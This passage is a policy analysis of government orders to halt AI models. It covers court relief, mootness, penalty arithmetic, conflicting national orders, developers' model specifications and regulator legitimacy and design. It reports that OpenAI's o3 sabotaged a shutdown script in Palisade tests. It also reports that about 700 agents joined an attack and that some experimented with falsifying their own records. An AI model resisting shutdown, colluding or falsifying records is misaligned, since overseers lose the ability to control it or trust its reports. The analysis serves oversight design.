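### Interim relief in the EU courts

A provider that wants a European Commission order suspended must challenge the order in the General Court and apply separately for suspension to the court's president, who can act before the Commission has replied. The provider must show that it has a serious legal argument, that it urgently risks serious and irreparable harm, and that its interests outweigh the opposing ones. Financial loss rarely counts as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival or would permanently change its market position.

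Even a provider that proves the first two points can lose on the third. Amazon challenged its duty under the Digital Services Act to publish a searchable record of the advertisements on its site, and the General Court's president suspended the duty in September 2023. The vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed that decision in March 2024. He accepted that Amazon had a serious argument and would probably suffer irreparable harm, but refused the suspension because it could have delayed the law's aims for years. The Commission would also argue against delay in a case about a dangerous model, probably with more force.

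### When officials withdraw the order

Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the Fable 5 order, claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). By 7 July, after the government lifted the order, Legion had dropped the case without a ruling, as Sawicki reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026).

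If Legion had continued, the government would probably have argued that the case was moot, meaning that no live dispute remained. West Virginia's governor made that argument successfully after he ended his pandemic restrictions. In *Eden, LLC v. Jim Justice* (Harris, 2022), the appeals court found no reasonable chance that the restrictions would return, so it vacated the lower court's judgment and ordered dismissal. Mootness can also undo a judgment already won. In *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State* (2007), an agency's letter during an appeal made an arms dispute moot, and the D.C. Circuit vacated the lower court's judgment.

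Officials cannot always end a lawsuit by reversing the action it challenges. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off its No Fly List and argued that his lawsuit was over. The Supreme Court let the case continue because the government had not shown that it would keep him off the list if the same reasons for listing him arose again. Law360's *Judge Questions Whether 'Lawfare' Fund Fight Is Really Moot* reports that a Virginia judge questioned whether the Trump administration had ended a case by abandoning its "Anti-Weaponization Fund", because she feared the fund could return in another form.

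A developer that wants a ruling should therefore ask officials for a written promise not to issue the same order again. A refusal is evidence that the dispute is still live. Courts can also hear a dispute that ended before they could rule on it, if it is likely to recur between the same parties. An 18-day order is short enough, but a customer such as Legion would find it harder than Anthropic to show that another order would affect it.

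### Worked example: defying an order under H.R. 9917

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). This example assumes that Congress has passed the July draft. At noon on Monday 3 May 2027, the Secretary of Homeland Security orders a company to shut down a model. The company keeps it running and asks for reconsideration exactly 48 hours later. The Secretary does not reply, so the request counts as refused on 10 May. The company goes to court that day. The court takes 30 days to decide on a stay and 200 days to issue a final ruling, as it did in Anthropic's case.

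| Event | Days since the order | Maximum penalty at $20 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| Request for reconsideration, 5 May | 2 | $40 million |
| Deemed refusal and court petition, 10 May | 7 | $140 million |
| Decision on a stay, 9 June | 37 | $740 million |
| Last day to petition the court, 2 July | 60 | $1.2 billion |
| Final ruling, 26 November | 207 | $4.14 billion |

The 60 days run from the order, not from the agency's refusal to reconsider it, so a company that waits seven days for that refusal has 53 left. It can't safely petition the court during those seven days, because the appeals court in Washington generally rejects a petition as premature while the same party is still asking the agency to reconsider. The agency's later refusal does not revive the petition. A company that needs a stay at once should consider skipping reconsideration.

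These are maximum figures. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Secretary must consider the company's good faith and whether it disclosed the violation. The company would probably owe nothing if a court held the order invalid. But a company that was 75% sure of winning would still face an expected penalty of up to $185 million by 9 June, a quarter of $740 million.

A rich company might still prefer to pay the penalty, because a model that earns more than $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, brings in more than the maximum penalty. The Secretary would have more leverage by referring the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to order the shutdown. A company that defied the order would be in contempt.

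### Worked example: stopping a safe model or running a dangerous one

All the figures in this example are invented. Stopping a model costs its developer and customers $10 million a day, or $180 million for an 18-day halt. If the officials are right about the danger, running the model for those 18 days will cause $20 billion of damage. The developer could instead restrict the model, which would cost $40 million and prevent 90% of the damage. The developer thinks there is a 2% chance that the officials are right.

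| Choice | Cost of stopping or restricting | Expected damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | None | $400 million | $400 million |
| Restrict the model | $40 million | $40 million | $80 million |
| Stop completely | $180 million | None | $180 million |

A complete stop is better than carrying on when the chance of danger is above 0.9%, which is $180 million divided by $20 billion. So a developer may have good reason to stop even if it thinks the order is almost certainly mistaken. Restriction is the cheapest option when the chance is between about 0.2% and 7%, and a complete stop is cheapest above that. If the possible damage were only $1 billion, a complete stop would be better than carrying on only if the chance of danger were above 18%.

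One objection is that this rule rewards baseless orders. An official who wanted to stop a model would only have to allege a large enough disaster, and if developers always obeyed, officials would have little reason to gather evidence. If this encouraged so many bad orders that only one in 200 was right, then by the same calculation the expected damage from ignoring an unexplained order would be $100 million, less than the $180 million cost of a complete stop. Hegseth's post shows that officials do issue instructions with no legal basis.

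A developer can reduce this problem by halting only briefly at first. A three-day halt costs $30 million and gives officials time to produce evidence. If they produce none, the developer can lower its estimate of the danger and press for a stay or a narrower order. It may still have to obey, because a valid order is binding regardless of the calculation.

### Conflicting orders from two governments

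If one government orders a developer to stop and another merely permits the model, stopping satisfies both. The developer must still decide how widely to stop. A Commission withdrawal order applies to the EU market, so a developer could block EU customers and continue elsewhere. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice similarly held that EU law did not require Google to remove search results worldwide under the "right to be forgotten", although it did not rule out broader orders.

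An American order is harder to confine to American users. US courts presume that a statute applies only within the country unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, but shutting down servers in Virginia is an act within the United States even if it cuts off users in Paris. The July draft of H.R. 9917 has no clause limiting a shutdown to American users.

Some conflicts remain however much the developer stops:

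| First government | Second government | Possible way out |
|---|---|---|
| Orders a shutdown | Orders continued supply | Ask the second government for an exemption; supply an older model |
| Orders deletion of the weights | Orders their preservation | Ask both to accept a sealed copy held by a neutral party |
| Demands access to the weights | Forbids foreigners to see them | Apply for a licence; offer tests that don't reveal the weights |

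The first is plausible, since Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude on his terms. The third could arise under existing law. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights for testing, but an American order like the one against Fable 5 would require a licence before European testers could see the weights, even in California.

Sometimes one jurisdiction's law forbids companies from complying with another's. A 1996 EU regulation prohibits European companies from complying with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. The foreign laws listed in the regulation do not include export controls on AI models, but the EU could add them.

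A developer in such a conflict should tell both governments promptly and ask each for permission to do what the other requires. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a Swiss company could not hand over bank records to an American court without breaking Swiss law. The Supreme Court held that the lower court should not have dismissed the company's case, because it had tried in good faith to comply. A developer that deliberately created the conflict, for instance by moving its weights abroad after receiving an order, could expect much less sympathy.

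### What developers tell their models

An AI model can also receive an instruction from someone whose authority is unclear. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should give priority to instructions from Anthropic, then from businesses that build products on it, then from users, though this order is not strict. Claude should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and should examine requests to remove restrictions more closely than requests to be more careful. It can therefore accept a doubtful instruction to stop more readily than one to continue.

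Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that if Anthropic genuinely tells Claude to stop, Claude should comply and express any disagreement openly. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights or is training it without authorisation, it should withdraw its help and become passive. Even then, it should not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist shutdown. Anthropic bases its final say partly on its responsibility for Claude under current laws and norms, not on a claim to special wisdom.

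OpenAI's Model Spec also ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's rules first, then those of the developer that built the product, then the user's. Text in a web page, a file or a tool's output has no authority by default, so a halt order found in an email would be information for an agent to consider, not a command. The document tells models not to pursue self-preservation or evade shutdown. A model working independently must have an agreed point at which it stops and waits for permission to continue.

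Neither company asks its model to decide whether a government order is lawful. This is sensible, because a model in a single conversation can rarely check a signature or a statute, and anyone could fake an official order to manipulate it. But it leaves a gap if a government validly orders Anthropic to halt Claude and Anthropic refuses. Claude would presumably keep following Anthropic's instructions unless it saw extreme misconduct by the company, in which case it should again become passive under the constitution.

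Models also do not always behave as these documents intend. In tests Palisade Research published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script even after the researchers told it to allow the shutdown. A developer carrying out a halt order should therefore itself cut off the model's servers, accounts and credentials, and confirm from outside the model that it has stopped.

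## Judging legitimacy, and designing a body that can survive a challenge

A valid order can still fail if the people who must carry it out reject the body that issued it. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but a staff revolt helped reverse the decision within days. Resistance to a regulator can be quieter. A developer that thinks the regulator is biased or incompetent may answer every question accurately but volunteer nothing else, even though it knows far more about its model than any official does.

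### Five accounts of legitimacy

In *Problem Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, Scharpf (2006) argues that people who consider a government legitimate feel obliged to comply even when a policy hurts them and they could easily avoid punishment. In modern democracies this belief has two sources. Input legitimacy comes from institutions that respond to what the governed want, mainly through elections. Output legitimacy comes from institutions that generally solve common problems well. The more a policy damages important interests, the more legitimacy it needs, so a body that can shut down a company's main product needs a stronger claim to legitimacy than one that publishes test results. Scharpf adds that output legitimacy is different from satisfaction with a particular result, so a body does not gain it through one well-judged halt or lose it through one mistake.

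In *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, Schmidt and Wood (2019) judge the process that turns public demands into policy by its accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. In their view, good procedure cannot make up for bad results or a lack of public participation, but bad procedure can discredit even good results and broad participation. The Fable 5 order had this weakness because it was unexplained, even if officials were right about the danger. The four criteria can also conflict, since a regulator that invites everyone to help write its standards may hear mostly from companies.

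For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone in 1984 and 804 of them again a year later. Interviewers asked how often they broke six everyday laws, including those against speeding, littering and shoplifting, and what they thought of the police and courts. People who considered the authorities legitimate reported obeying the law more often, even after Tyler allowed for their fear of getting caught. Their opinion of the authorities depended more on fair treatment than on a favourable outcome.

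Tyler relied on people's own accounts of their behaviour. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the later research in 2017 and found little evidence that fairer procedures cause people to obey more. A company with lawyers and investors may also behave differently from a motorist. Tyler's findings therefore suggest, but don't prove, that a developer would accept a halt more readily from a body that had listened to it first.

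Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority normally deserves obedience if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. A developer already has good reason not to help anyone build a biological weapon. But competition may tempt it to underestimate the risk, and it cannot see incidents inside rival laboratories. If a regulator can make up for these weaknesses, the developer should let the regulator's order replace its own weighing of the risks.

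On Raz's account, a regulator might have authority over a start-up with no security team but not over a laboratory whose evaluators are better than the regulator's. It could still have authority over that laboratory if it solved a coordination problem, such as a race in which no company wants to slow down alone. Critics such as Scott Hershovitz object that expertise is not enough, because people are also entitled to a say in the rules that bind them.

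In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a standard of legitimacy for institutions without an electorate, such as the World Trade Organization. They argued that the consent of states is not enough to make an institution legitimate, since many states are undemocratic, and that global democracy is not yet possible. Their standard requires the continuing consent of democratic states. The institution must also respect basic human rights, provide benefits that no feasible alternative would, and follow its own rules and goals. Outsiders must have enough information to challenge both its work and how it is held accountable.

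This standard suits an international AI inspectorate, and perhaps a private evaluator whose reports governments use. It compares a body with realistic alternatives, so a flawed inspectorate could be legitimate when the only alternative is no inspection, and lose its legitimacy once a better inspectorate becomes possible.

### Six questions

Together, the five accounts suggest six tests for a certifying or halting body.

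| Test | Question | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Did people who answer to voters give it this job? | Scharpf; Buchanan and Keohane |
| Independence | Can a developer or politician change its findings? | Scharpf; Buchanan and Keohane |
| Competence | Does it judge the danger better than the developer would alone? | Raz |
| Reasons | Does it explain its decisions well enough for others to check them? | Schmidt and Wood |
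| Appeal | Can affected people contest a decision before it does lasting harm? | Tyler |
| Accountability | Who can correct, punish or replace it? | Scharpf; Schmidt and Wood |

A testing firm that only gives advice can operate with a weak mandate, but a body that can halt a model needs good answers to all six questions. Scharpf doubts that strength in one dimension of legitimacy can fully make up for weakness in another.

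### Whom the public trusts

Surveys measure descriptive legitimacy, meaning what people actually accept. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to run safety tests on AI. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found little trust in the alternatives, with 62% of US adults having little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively and 59% having little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

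Pew also asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. These results favour independent testers, and suggest that the European Commission would start with more trust abroad than its American counterparts. But all three surveys took place before the incidents of summer 2026, and they asked about governments and experts in general. Few respondents could have had an opinion of a particular body such as the AI Office.

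### Independence: who paid for the Hugging Face investigation

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led to an unusually detailed outside investigation of a frontier developer. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The investigation reportedly used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI therefore supplied both the tool and the funding for an investigation of itself.

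METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms the estimate. METR took no payment from OpenAI but, following its standard policy, accepted free credits. It used them to run OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because there was too much material for the three investigators to read themselves. The credits covered a cost that a small nonprofit might struggle to meet.

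OpenAI's control over the investigation was probably a greater threat to METR's independence than the credits. OpenAI set the dates it covered, added one of the seven questions and could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators could not run the main model involved. The agreed scope also left out whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well the company had investigated the attack, both of which a regulator would particularly want to know. METR admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again and that this affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

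METR's report does not appear to flatter OpenAI. METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that some had experimented with falsifying their own records. It also stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from the redactions METR noted.

Using GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis also raises doubts about accuracy. About 5% of the attacking agents were running on the same model, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, called the work a "slop-vestigation", according to The Next Web. METR argues, correctly, that it could not have done a similar investigation in the time without AI help, but a model from a competing developer might have been safer.

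METR depends mainly on donations and has never accepted money from AI companies. It refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, a stricter rule than the one its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, described earlier in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*. It also earns a little from a contract to advise the European AI Office, so it helps a regulator while depending on companies for access. If METR applied to become a Californian IVO, the free credits might count against its independence but would not automatically disqualify it.

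Recent work on AI auditing has tried to define independence more precisely. METR's staff helped write AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A six-day evaluation under OpenAI's terms would probably rank near the bottom. These proposals for good practice don't measure how much a conflict of interest changes an AI auditor's findings.

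Better evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 473 factories. Some were randomly assigned an auditor who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund and whose measurements were sometimes repeated by other inspectors. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, and smoke is easier to measure again than a model's intentions. Even so, it strongly supports using a central fund to cover AI auditors' fees and computing costs, with developers contributing but not choosing the auditor.

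### Competence: the capacity of the AI Office

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, relaying Politico, counts 37 officials, and Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* estimates about 35, out of some 145 in the whole Office. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. These may be the same team, since the numbers are so close.

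More than 30 companies received the Commission's first information requests, so the unit had roughly one person per company. The researcher Théophile Touzet told Dagens PS that the work would probably need more than 150 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Recruitment is slow because the EU pays too little to compete with AI companies. The unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 until January 2026, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an experienced official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety.

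A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts serving two-year terms can help the Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). At least 80% must come from the EU or closely associated European countries, and no country may have more than three. The panel can issue formal warnings about models and, if a third of its members agree, ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider. Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, criticised the Hugging Face investigation for using flawed tools to make up for "completely inadequate human time". The Office also has a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

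These advisers widen the Office's expertise but cannot replace full-time staff. The unit can probably examine a few models well, especially if it hires outside testers, but it is unlikely to check every developer's claims itself. In a November open letter, several advocacy groups complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The groups want the Office to verify claims about computing power and test results.

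### Three fears

People who disagree about halting bodies often fear different failures, and one of these is that companies or politicians will control the regulator. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the EU AI Office enforces rules whose key terms still depend partly on providers' own criteria, including when to stop testing. In the United States, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of the federal testing centre, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The magazine attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The administration also stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, which neither regulators' need for advice from developers nor elected leaders' freedom to choose officials they trust explains.

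Others fear that review will slow useful work. AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (2025) criticised a different bill, on automated decisions, for assuming that human oversight improves results whatever the cost. California's water board warned that the bill's broad definitions might cover Excel workbooks. A law limited to the largest developers avoids that problem, but it can still delay a model that would help hospitals find flaws in their software. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen argues that good regulation builds the trust that innovation needs (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026). In the Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted safety rules even if they slowed development, which suggests public support for some delay but doesn't show that any particular delay is worthwhile.

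A third group fears that nobody will be able to stop a dangerous system in time. According to Transformer, the federal centre has some of Washington's best technical staff. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June order, but it had little influence on the decision. In November, the European Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents.

These fears call for conflicting solutions. Scharpf points out that each safeguard against abuse usually gives someone else a chance to block action. Those who expect political abuse will want several people to agree before a halt, while those who expect a fast-moving disaster will want one official to be able to act within an hour. The law could reduce this conflict by letting one official order a halt of a few days and requiring stronger evidence and a second decision-maker for a longer one.

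### Eight design choices

A statute gives a body that can halt AI models a mandate and powers that a court will recognise. It also protects the body from a new president, who could take just a day to abolish a unit created by executive order. But legislation is slow, and its technical definitions can become outdated. Britain's AI Security Institute began work quickly and gained influence without a statute. That makes sense for a body that only gives advice, but one that can halt models should have a statute that fixes its powers and lets it update technical thresholds through a public process.

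Fixed terms make it harder to punish officials for unwelcome findings. The AI Board has moved toward this by replacing its rotating chair with one elected for two years. But a fixed term also protects a poor appointee, and a short one leaves the official looking for the next job. In the United States, Congress can no longer protect commissioners with executive power from dismissal, so a fixed term would probably protect only people who test and advise.

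A named line of succession prevents arguments over who may sign an order when the head of the body leaves. But it may give that power to someone unqualified, or let a departing official install an ally. The law should list offices instead of people, require technical experience for each, and use the same list for every kind of vacancy.

Separating the assessor from the decider lets testers report a danger without having to defend the economic cost of a halt. But the decider can then ignore them, as may have happened in June. Requiring the decider to reply in writing would partly solve this. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents but cannot ground aircraft, and the Transportation Department must reply in writing to its recommendations within 90 days. A recommendation for a halt order should get a reply within days.

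The assessor also needs a legal right of access. METR has called for outside investigators to be allowed to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, wanted legislation to make access compulsory after severe incidents. Investigators would then not have to worry about whether a company would invite them back, though some companies might record less about their own failures.

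Published standards let developers plan, and they give judges something to check the body's decisions against. However, a developer that knows the exact tests can train its model to pass them, and a detailed standard can miss new dangers. A body can publish what it considers unacceptable while keeping the test questions secret. Martino Lena suggests a public taxonomy of the choices developers make about safety, without prescribing those choices. This would help outsiders compare companies but would not by itself determine when a model must be halted.

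If emergency orders expire automatically, officials must produce evidence to extend a halt. But a developer can wait out an order while the danger remains, and renewals can become routine. U.S. presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. A second decision-maker should therefore approve each extension.

Fast court review provides that second decision-maker and makes a ruling before the order expires more likely. But judges must then decide technical questions quickly, sometimes on secret evidence. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled a week after hearing argument, but the case had already spent seven months in an appeals court. A law on AI could limit the first halt to 14 days, require the government to send its evidence to the court within three days, and require a judge's approval for any extension. Based on the preliminary rulings in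 Anthropic's Pentagon cases, this timetable seems demanding but realistic if the judge decides only whether the halt may continue.

Finally, the law needs a rule for certificates whose issuing body loses its authority. Letting them continue protects developers and customers who did nothing wrong, but it may keep an unsafe model on the market. The AI Act's compromise for notified bodies is to extend certificates for a limited time under a replacement body, and this would suit frontier models too. If the original body lost its authority because of fraud or incompetent testing, its certificates should be suspended until the replacement has checked them. The replacement will need the test records, so certifiers should deposit secure copies with a public authority. Because these copies would attract thieves, the most sensitive material, such as model weights, should stay with the developer under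 a legal duty to preserve it.
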